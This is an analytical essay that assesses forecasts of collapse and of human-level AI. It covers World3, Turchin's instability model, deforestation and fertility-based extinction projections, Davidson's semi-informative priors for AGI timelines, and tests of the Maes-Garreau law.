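The main reason was higher yields. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain if farmers gave it enough fertiliser and water. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell, but this explains little of what happened in the 1970s, because each birth avoided in that decade meant only one fewer small child to feed.

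### How World3 works

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows, Meadows and colleagues used a computer model of the whole world economy instead of a single trend. They wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) traces the model, World3, to the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who founded system dynamics.

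World3 consists of stocks, quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. The main stocks are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Growth is driven by two reinforcing loops, in which more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for building factories. Deaths and equipment wearing out counteract these loops. The stocks also affect one another. For example, industry supplies fertiliser to farms, but its pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives.

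A simplified equation for industrial capital K shows how growth can turn into decline:

dK/dt = i(1 − f)K/v − K/L

Here v is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, i is the share of output that goes into new capital, L is the average life of equipment, and f is the share of capital used only to obtain resources. Suppose v is 3, i is 35 per cent and L is 14 years. When resources are plentiful and f is 5 per cent, capital grows by about 4 per cent a year. As the best ores and wells run out, f rises, and once it passes 39 per cent, equipment wears out faster than industry replaces it.

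In the "standard run", which assumes that the world keeps developing as it did before 1970, industry shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on it decline too. Population keeps rising for some years because so many people are young, then falls as the death rate climbs. When Meadows and colleagues stabilised only population or only capital, the model still overshot its limits and collapsed. Collapse here means that later generations would be much worse off than earlier ones, as Herrington (2022) explains in a paper for the Club of Rome, and not that humanity would go extinct.

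EncycloReader gives figures for this run, which the table compares with what has happened since.

| Quantity | Standard run | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 | 6 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Peak population | 7 billion in 2030 | Passed 7 billion in 2011, now about 8.3 billion |
| Industrial output per person | Peaks in 2015 | Higher in 2023 than in 2015 |
| Food per person | Peaks in 2015 | Still rising after 2015 |
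| Persistent pollution | Peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970s level | Not yet due |

Taken literally, then, the run has already failed on three of its five figures.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) forecast that if growth trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline. Its 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, called collapse "within another few decades" the most likely result if nothing significant changed. Both forecasts have a condition, a rough date and a rough probability. Meadows and colleagues would not have accepted a year-by-year check of their graphs as a test, because they deliberately left the time axis vague and wrote that the graphs showed only the general behaviour of the system, not exact predictions for any year. That caveat covers an error of five or ten years, but a century of continued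 growth would still prove the 1972 forecast wrong.

Economists objected that World3 has no prices. In a real economy, a scarce metal becomes expensive, so mining companies look for more of it and manufacturers use something else. A group at the University of Sussex reran the model in 1973 and found that steady improvements of one or two per cent a year in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The main disagreement is over whether such improvements can continue, and anyone running the model has to assume an answer.

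### Comparing World3 with the data

In 2008, the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with thirty years of data, and in 2012 he compared them with forty years. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard run fitted best both times.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, tested four scenarios from a 2005 version of the model and found a different best fit. The data came closest to a scenario with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, and to one with rapid technological progress, in which output declines but does not collapse. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted worst. But Herrington notes that the differences between scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

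Because those differences are small, the comparisons reveal little about collapse. All the scenarios show growth until about the present and diverge only afterwards. If a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 4 per cent a year, it runs out after 60 years. Twice as much of it would last 76 years. Consumption is identical in both cases for the first 60 years, so even perfect data on consumption would not reveal how much is left. A match during the growth phase shows that the book estimated growth well, which many forecasters of the time did not, but the book is famous for its claim about the turn from growth to decline.

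Later versions of the model also drew on later data. Nebel and colleagues adjusted its constants to fit the record more closely, and the new version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade. Most of the peaks are higher and a few years later than in the earlier version. The collapse therefore does not depend on one outdated set of constants. This result doesn't count as a success for the 1972 forecast, because the same equations produce the collapse and the refit changed the date of the collapse.

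The two scenarios that Herrington found closest to the data can soon be properly tested, because both have growth stopping within about a decade of 2021. If industrial output and food per person are still rising in the late 2030s, both scenarios will have been wrong.

### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, predicted in *Nature* in 2010 that political instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the next decade and peak around 2020. His structural-demographic theory attributes instability to three pressures: falling living standards for ordinary people, competition within the elite, and a weak state. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe how the model combines them in a Political Stress Indicator. Its usual form is

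Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first factor, mass mobilisation potential, rises when wages fall behind output per person and when more of the population is urban and in its twenties. Elite mobilisation potential rises when people with wealth or degrees outnumber the positions of power available to them. State fiscal distress is public debt relative to the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the factors multiply, a 50% rise in all three makes stress about 3.4 times as high.

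Turchin also relied on a cycle. He had collected records of American political violence from 1780 to 2010 and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He explained the gap by saying that fifty years is long enough for elites to forget what happened last time (Fortune, 2024). Three peaks are a weak basis for a cycle, especially as there was no peak around 1820.

Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast themselves, using an international archive of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots "increased dramatically" in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other western European countries during the decade. Turchin (2020) writes that they began this work in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and that they published their data and code. The forecast was a real success because Turchin named a direction,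 a region and a decade in advance, and could have been wrong.

It is less clear how much the success supports the theory. The authors scored their own forecast, and the 2010 article had not specified how many riots would count as a success. The model used American data, so the forecast for western Europe had much less evidence behind it. Protest also increased in the same years in Hong Kong, Chile and the Arab countries, whose elites and public debts differed greatly from those of the United States. This suggests a shared cause, such as smartphones and social media, which the indicator leaves out. Fortune found it hard to disagree with Turchin in hindsight, but the first event it cited was the pandemic, which the model did not forecast.

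Laura Spinney reported in *Nature* in 2012 that most academic historians were deeply sceptical of this kind of work because they regard history as a mixture of chance, individual quirks and unrepeatable situations.

It is also too early to say whether unrest peaked around 2020. Turchin told Time in 2020 that such crises typically last five to fifteen years, so a decline starting anywhere from 2025 to 2035 would fit that estimate. None of the governments in question has fallen, so a correct forecast of instability is not evidence for forecasts of collapse.

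### Collapse from deforestation

The physicists Mauro Bologna and Gerardo Aquino published a much simpler model in *Scientific Reports* in 2020. They concluded that civilisation had a few decades left before an irreversible collapse, and at best a 10 per cent chance of avoiding one. Their model has two equations, for population N and forest area R:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

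In the first equation, population grows until it reaches βR, the number of people the forests can support. In the second, forests regrow towards their original area R_c, while people clear them at a rate proportional to both population and remaining forest. Clearing lowers βR while population is still growing, and population has to fall once the two meet.

The predicted collapse follows from assuming that the number of people the Earth can support is proportional to its forest area. Forests matter for rainfall, soil and climate, but nobody has shown that halving them would halve the possible population, and people have often cleared forest to grow more food. The date depends on β, the number of people each square kilometre of forest can support, which no one can measure. There are now about 200 people for every square kilometre of forest, and the ratio is rising by about 1 per cent a year.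 At that pace, the population would reach the limit in about 40 years if β is 300, or about 125 years if it is 700.

Bologna and Aquino estimated that the forests would disappear in 100 to 200 years, based on a loss of about 200,000 square kilometres a year between 2000 and 2012. That rate of loss leaves out regrowth. The United Nations put the net loss in the 2010s at about 47,000 square kilometres a year. At that rate, the forests would last more than 800 years.

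The 10 per cent is the chance that humanity becomes advanced enough to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures the energy of a whole star, before population collapses. The model includes no other escape, such as planting trees or clearing fewer of them. The 90 per cent chance of collapse in news reports was therefore the chance of failing to reach a very remote technology in time.

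### Extinction from falling birth rates

The newest forecasts start from falling fertility rather than the population growth that worried Ehrlich. According to F&D (2025), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations puts world fertility at 2.24 children per woman and expects it to fall below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population constant, around 2050. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis which found that humanity is probably below replacement this year for the first time. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child expensive.

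In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) used this decline to project a date for human extinction. New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025) gave the date as 2339, but the August 2025 version of the paper gives 2394. The two demographers divided the number of children under five by the number of adults aged 15 to 44. This ratio fell from 0.197 in 2019 to 0.183 in 2024, a drop of 7.5 per cent. They kept death rates at each age constant and repeated the drop every five years.

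| Year | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 16.7 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2374 | 4 |
| 2394 | 0 |

The whole result comes from that one drop. With the paper's own survival rates, a ratio of about 0.172 keeps the population constant. The 2024 ratio is higher than this, so if it had stayed the same, the population would have kept growing slowly and there would be no date. The five years also include the pandemic. Part of the drop reflects ageing, because the number of adults aged 35 to 44, who have relatively few children, grew by almost 9 per cent. If the ratio counts only adults aged 15 to 34, it falls by 5.5 per cent instead of 7.5. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that the age mix affects the ratio but think it makes no substantive difference.

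Longer records show how unreliable such a short trend can be. *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) reports that world population growth fell from 1.8 per cent a year in 1988 to 1.25 per cent in 2005. Extending that decline would have put the end of growth in about 2044. The rate then stopped falling for a decade, and extending that pause would have implied that the population would keep growing indefinitely.

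Like the 1960 doomsday equation, the forecast extrapolates a trend to an end date, but its trend runs downward. The 1960 formula reaches infinity, whereas a ratio that falls by 7.5 per cent each time never reaches zero, so the year 2394 comes from rounding to whole people and assuming that nobody lives past 110. By 2299 the trend implies roughly one child for every thirty women, a level no society has come near.

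Changing the data or the assumptions moves the date considerably. With United Nations figures, the same method gives 2430. *A Regionally-Based Probabilistic Forecast of Human Extinction* (Swanson, 2025) projects five regions separately and gets 2415, with Asia dying out first and Oceania last. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes that fertility stops falling at some floor. The population drops below 10,000 by the year 3000 if that floor is 1.35 children per woman, and in 2434 if it is 0.6.

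For the year 2300, the published projections differ by a factor of more than 10,000:

| Projection | World population in 2300 |
|---|---|
| Extension of United Nations models | 2 to 26 billion, median 7.5 billion |
| *The Great Filter hypothesis*, floor of 1.35 | 1 billion |
| Swanson's regional forecast | 767,000 to 997,000 |

The first row comes from a study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that Nater (2023) describes in *Between 2 and 26 billion?*. Its range is wide because small differences in fertility compound over eleven generations. Swanson's range is a 66 per cent interval, and its narrowness shows that it leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether the 2020–2025 trend will continue.

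There are good reasons to doubt that below-replacement fertility will continue for centuries. In a forum discussion of *Below-replacement fertility is perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around*, one commenter argues that such a large fall in population would transform society, so there is no reason to expect today's birth rates to persist. The commenter adds that any group with higher fertility would come to dominate. A group of one million people growing by 1 per cent a year would number about 40 million by 2394. The reply is that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, so perhaps none will stay above replacement. That is possible, but extinction would require every group to stay below replacement for many generations. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) found in *Long-term population projections* that earlier long-range projections had not quantified a rebound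 to replacement fertility, and added scenarios that include one.

### Can anyone score a warning?

These forecasts differ greatly in how soon, and how clearly, they could fail.

| Forecast | What would count as failure | When it could show | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1968 | No mass famine in the 1970s | 1980 | Failed |
| World3 standard run, 1972 | Output and food per person keep rising | From about 2015 | Peaks late, turn not yet seen |
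| Turchin, 2010 | Unrest doesn't increase | 2020 | Increase confirmed, peak uncertain |
| Bologna and Aquino, 2020 | No collapse after "a few decades" | About 2060 | Open |
| Swanson and Tayman, 2025 | The child-adult ratio stops falling | 2029 | Open |

Defenders of a failed forecast often say that it was a warning, and that it failed because people listened. Forecasts can be self-defeating in this way, but the claim needs evidence that people made the changes the forecaster said were necessary, and that the warning was one of their reasons.

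Ehrlich's famine forecast can't be defended as a warning that worked. He had said that no programme started in 1968 could prevent the deaths, so a rescue contradicts the forecast, and India had bought its new wheat two years before the book appeared. If growth continues through the 2030s, World3 can't be defended that way either. In Herrington's comparison, the stabilised world that *The Limits to Growth* recommended fitted the data worst, so the world has mostly ignored its advice.

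A forecast also can't fail if its condition guarantees its outcome. "Humans will die out if births keep falling towards zero" is true of any species and needs no data. Swanson and Tayman's forecast could turn out wrong only because they also call a recovery in fertility improbable. Their trend implies a child-adult ratio of 0.169 in 2029 and 0.156 in 2034, which can be checked. Even if both figures turn out right, they will be little evidence for the forecast for 2394, since the doomsday equation stayed close to the world's population for more than thirty years before it failed.

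Researchers can still judge a warning that people heeded if its mechanism leaves evidence before the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the worst damage was avoided. But measurements over Antarctica had shown that the gases were destroying ozone, so the chemists deserve credit for their warning. World3 allows a similar check. In the standard run, the share of capital that goes into obtaining resources rises for years before output falls, so economists could detect the mechanism even if governments acted in time to prevent the collapse.

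## What date does a base rate give for human-level AI?

Nobody has yet built a machine that matches people at every kind of thinking, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for that event has only years of failed attempts to count. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to get a probability from such a record. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) adapts his method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Its central estimate is a chance of about 8 per cent that AGI will be developed by the end of 2036.

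### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for tomorrow. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

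For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failed years, the rule gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson started counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so he had 64 failures by the end of 2020. That gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

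This is almost the same as Gott's rule. After n years of failed attempts, the chance that AGI still doesn't exist m years later is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), so the median wait is about as long as people have already been trying. At the end of 2026, after 70 years of failed attempts, the median date is 2097.

The rule's weakness is its starting point. Before any failures, it gives a 1/2 chance of success in the next trial, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if each lasts a month. Later failures lower the estimate, but it starts higher than anyone familiar with ambitious research would have chosen.

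### Choosing a lower starting point

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. If this is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

The constant v, which he calls the number of virtual successes, controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. A smaller v makes them count for more. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1. The chance of success at some point in the next m years is then

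m/(N − 1 + n + m)

In 1956, when n is zero, the median wait is N − 1 years, so choosing 1/300 means giving AGI an even chance of taking more than 299 years from then.

He called the result "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works. It is meant to be the estimate someone would make if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only a yearly report on how much effort went into AI and whether anyone had built AGI.

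To set the first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, allowing for faster progress in recent times | Below 1/130 |
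| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | An assumed ten projects, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant, but its median of 75 years comes only from fields that succeeded. The cautious estimate allows for this by giving AGI only a 25 per cent chance in its first hundred years. The second class has only two members, the same number as the economic transitions behind Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode. The conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts did not deliberately pick hard ones, but proving a theorem is not much like building a machine.

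Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the arguments for it fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Seventy failed years

At the end of 2026 there are 70 failed years, and 10 remain until the end of 2036. Davidson's central value and Laplace's rule give these chances of AGI in that decade:

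1/300: 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

Laplace: 10/(1 + 70 + 10) = 10/81 ≈ 12%

Both lines use the same 70 past years and 10 future ones, so their results differ only because one uses 299 where the other uses 1. Under Laplace's rule, the 70 years without success cut the chance of success within the next ten years from 91 per cent to 12 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they cut it only from 3.2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from 70 years of failure.

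| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 3095 |

The other inputs matter much less, provided the first-trial probability is low. Davidson estimates that a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's in about 2000. Starting the count then raises Laplace's figure from 12 to 27 per cent, but raises the figure for a first-trial probability of 1/300 only from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent. Setting v to 0.5 lowers the 1/300 figure to 2.2 per cent.

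You could also argue for a much earlier start, since people have tried to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would make the chance tiny. Davidson replied that technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years. Including it lowered his 2020 estimate of the chance by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent.

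A long record of failure therefore can't justify near-certainty that AGI is far away. Anyone who uses this method and gets a 1 per cent chance by 2036 must have started with the view that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial. One was a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He justified the use of percentages with a model of research from the economist Charles Jones:

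dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, integrating the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. Each 1 per cent increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumed that each of these increases has the same unknown chance of reaching AGI.

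A field that grows at a steady rate takes the same number of these steps every year, and a faster-growing field takes more. Davidson used 4.3 per cent a year as the normal growth of research, based on the United States since 1930, and 11 per cent for AI, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. At those rates, one year of AI research is worth about 2.5 normal years. The 64 failures up to 2020 become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

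40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

This is about twice the 4.2 per cent that Davidson got by counting calendar years.

His other trial was a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single AI system. To choose a first-trial probability for it, he needed a way to convert between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimated that total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

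The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 7 per cent if the most expensive training run by that year cost $100 million, and 13 per cent if it cost $100 billion. He also tried basing the estimate on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, or that animal brains performed over the whole of evolution. Averaging all these versions, some of which start the count much later than 1956, gave 15 per cent.

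For his final estimate, Davidson initially put a weight of 30 per cent on each of the three kinds of trial and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020.

| Choice of inputs | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

Even the high estimate stays well below 50 per cent in 2100, so the method gives no median date this century. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, a similar milestone. They must have relied on other evidence or started with a much higher base rate.

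### Do the classes and units decide the answer?

Davidson chose his reference classes by judgement, and his reviewers suggested others. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would probably lower the estimate greatly. Another was the time from first imagining a technology to building it, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson agreed that different people would get different answers, but argued that several weak arguments together can still narrow the range.

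That defence works best against extreme values. It is less convincing for the choice between 1/100 and 1/1,000, which changes the chance for the next decade sixfold. Davidson used these four classes because he could get numbers from them, not because he thought they were the most relevant. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting in general lacks resolved forecasts to check its probabilities against.

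The choice of trial also matters a lot. Davidson's central estimate rose from 4 to 15 per cent when he defined trials by computation instead of years. He dealt with this partly by averaging over the three kinds of trial. He also advised giving less weight to research and computation if you already assumed rapid growth in effort when choosing the first-trial probability.

The formula also limits how much faster growth can raise the estimate, because faster growth adds to the past failures as well as to the future trials. If effort has grown at a steady rate since 1956, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 contain a fifth of all the trials up to 2036, however high that rate is. The chance of AGI in those years therefore can't exceed 20 per cent. Accelerating growth can push the chance above this limit, and one of Davidson's computation cases reaches 26 per cent. Spending has grown faster than his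 cautious assumption of $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

Another objection is that the model makes AGI most likely to arrive in its first year, 1957. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the model treats the development of AGI as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Real research builds on earlier results, so AGI had essentially no chance of arriving in 1957.

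Davidson replied with a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones.

However, this version assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. If you knew that exactly three independent achievements were missing, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20 per cent chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Knowing how many achievements are missing can therefore change the answer more than most modelling choices do.

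### How much weight can the prior bear in 2026?

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, to give a starting point that other evidence could change. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. He suggested correcting for it by assuming that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Since 2025 has now passed without AGI by his definition, 4.6 per cent is the closest thing to a current version of that estimate, although it still uses his old forecasts of research and computation.

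He also described when such a prior is useless. A base rate doesn't help predict the release of the next iPhone after Apple has announced the date. Our knowledge of AI's future in 2026 is somewhere between that case and complete ignorance. METR has measured AI systems completing tasks that take skilled people many hours, and has found that progress at Anthropic sped up. These measurements don't give a date for AGI, but they are much more informative than the fact that 70 years of research have not produced it.

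Recent work on forecasting gives base rates little attention. In the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, the methods chapter has sections on expert surveys, prediction markets, computation-based models and trend extrapolation, but none on base-rate priors. The review finds predictive value in trends in computing power, investment, and scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the resources used to train it. Davidson's researcher and computation trials include some of this information, but they count effort without measuring what it achieved.

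The table uses Bayes's rule to show how much the starting point still matters. It takes the prior odds of AGI by 2036 and multiplies them by each of two illustrative factors. Each factor is how many times more likely the capability evidence is if AGI will arrive by then than if it won't.

| First-trial probability | Prior chance by 2036 | Evidence 10 times as likely | Evidence 100 times as likely |
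|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 58% | 93% |

With a factor of 10, AGI by 2036 is either unlikely or more likely than not, depending on the prior. With a factor of 100, the prior matters less, but the probability still ranges from about even to near-certain. Nobody can measure the true factor, and it may be modest, because AI could also improve rapidly for several years and then level off short of AGI.

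The calculation is more useful in reverse, as a check on confident forecasts. To get from a first-trial probability of 1/300 to a 90 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster has to believe that the evidence is more than 300 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. With Laplace's rule as the starting point, a factor of about 64 is enough. A forecaster who uses computation as the trial must also avoid counting it twice, because its growth has already raised the prior and is part of the reason for the improvements in AI systems that are then treated as evidence.

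## Do predicted dates fall at a convenient distance?

Davidson used a formula, but most people who have publicly dated human-level AI relied at least partly on their own judgement. Critics suspect two biases. The first is to place the event within the forecaster's own lifetime, in the hope that it will save them from dying. The second is to always place it 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career. The main tests of both claims use predictions from 1950 to about 2012, so the results may not hold for forecasters of the 2020s.

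### Where the Maes-Garreau law came from

In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the technology writer Kevin Kelly traces the first claim to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers, which they thought a superhuman AI would soon make possible. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote in a book that the years matched for each of them. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

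The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope and extended the idea to other technologies. He suggested that once people think a technology is achievable, they tend to expect it within their lifetime. Kelly combined the two observations into the Maes-Garreau law, which states that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology are for dates before they expect to die.

Kelly and a researcher then collected all the predictions of a singularity they could find. Half gave a date the predictor would live to see, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak support for a law about most predictions, especially as such a long lifespan makes the test easy to pass. A 40-year-old could name any date in the next 60 years and fit the law.

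The chart's dates were also unreliable. It listed Bostrom as predicting a singularity in 2004, although he had spread his probability over the twenty-first century and beyond. It listed 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also given a range of 5 to 500 years. One critic added that searching for the word "singularity" would miss scientists who expected superhuman machines only long after their deaths.

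Whether a prediction falls within the forecaster's lifetime can depend on the lifespan assumed. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) includes as an example a 2016 prediction by Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, that the singularity would come in 2047, when he would be 89. That date is within his lifetime on Kelly's assumption but 19 years too late on Maes's. The article also claims that futurists prefer dates 15 to 25 years away and otherwise stay within their own lifetimes. Son's date was 31 years away, so it fits only the second pattern. Anyone who accepts either pattern as a sign of self-interest will find one in a large share of forecasts.

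Kelly also suggested a reason other than fear of death. The world is changing so fast, he argued, that people find it hard to imagine life after they are gone, so they place the events they can imagine before then. He noted that forecasts of several great changes, including the peak of world population, pointed to about 2040, when most baby boomers would be dead. The United Nations now puts the population peak in 2084, although the boomers' life expectancy has hardly changed, which suggests that demographers were following their data.

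### Testing the law

Better evidence comes from a collection of predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, judged that 95 of these gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

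If people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, giving a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. It used an edited version of the collection with 65 predictions, which excludes survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adds some missing predictions.

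With so few predictions, the test can rule out a strong effect but not a modest one. If all 65 entries had usable ages, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. A few people in the collection also predicted very distant dates, and such extreme values can strongly affect a correlation.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law more directly. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of that point. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) gives an earlier count of 6 out of 37. Some matches would occur without any bias. The median wait in AI Impacts' edited data is 30 years, so a 50-year-old who gave that answer and expected to live to 80 would predict AI for around the time of their own death. Maes's matches could have arisen in the same way if most of her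 colleagues were of similar ages and gave similar waits.

Kelly's wording requires only that most dates fall before the predictor's death. In a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions, slightly less than half, fell within the predictor's lifetime. When he used only each person's first prediction, the share was lower, at 19 of 46.

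However, Kelly's law covers favourable predictions, and these tests didn't separate people who looked forward to AI from people who feared it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but could hold for mind uploading, which might directly save a person from death. It suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. That would test wishful thinking better than age does, since young optimists can be as biased as old ones.

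The near-zero correlation between age and predicted wait is consistent with the other suspected bias, toward dates at a convenient distance. If everyone said "twenty years" regardless of age, the predicted wait would not vary with age.

### Over a third at 15 to 25 years

Few of the 95 predictions gave a clear date with a probability attached, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a prediction covered only partial or superhuman AI, he used its date without adjusting it.

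Of the 95 dates, 34 (36 per cent) were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Among dates no more than 75 years after the prediction, 40 per cent were 15 to 25 years after it. Armstrong and Sotala considered this only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

Armstrong's coding may have created part of the cluster. AI Impacts points out that his method may treat "within about 100 years" as a range and take the middle, which would place it 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years". "Within forty years" could likewise become a prediction of 20 years. Armstrong read passages from the sources to decide unclear cases, so the number of such changes is unknown. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. On the edited data, this gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's coding. That seven-year difference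 is large relative to the suspicious range, which is only about ten years wide.

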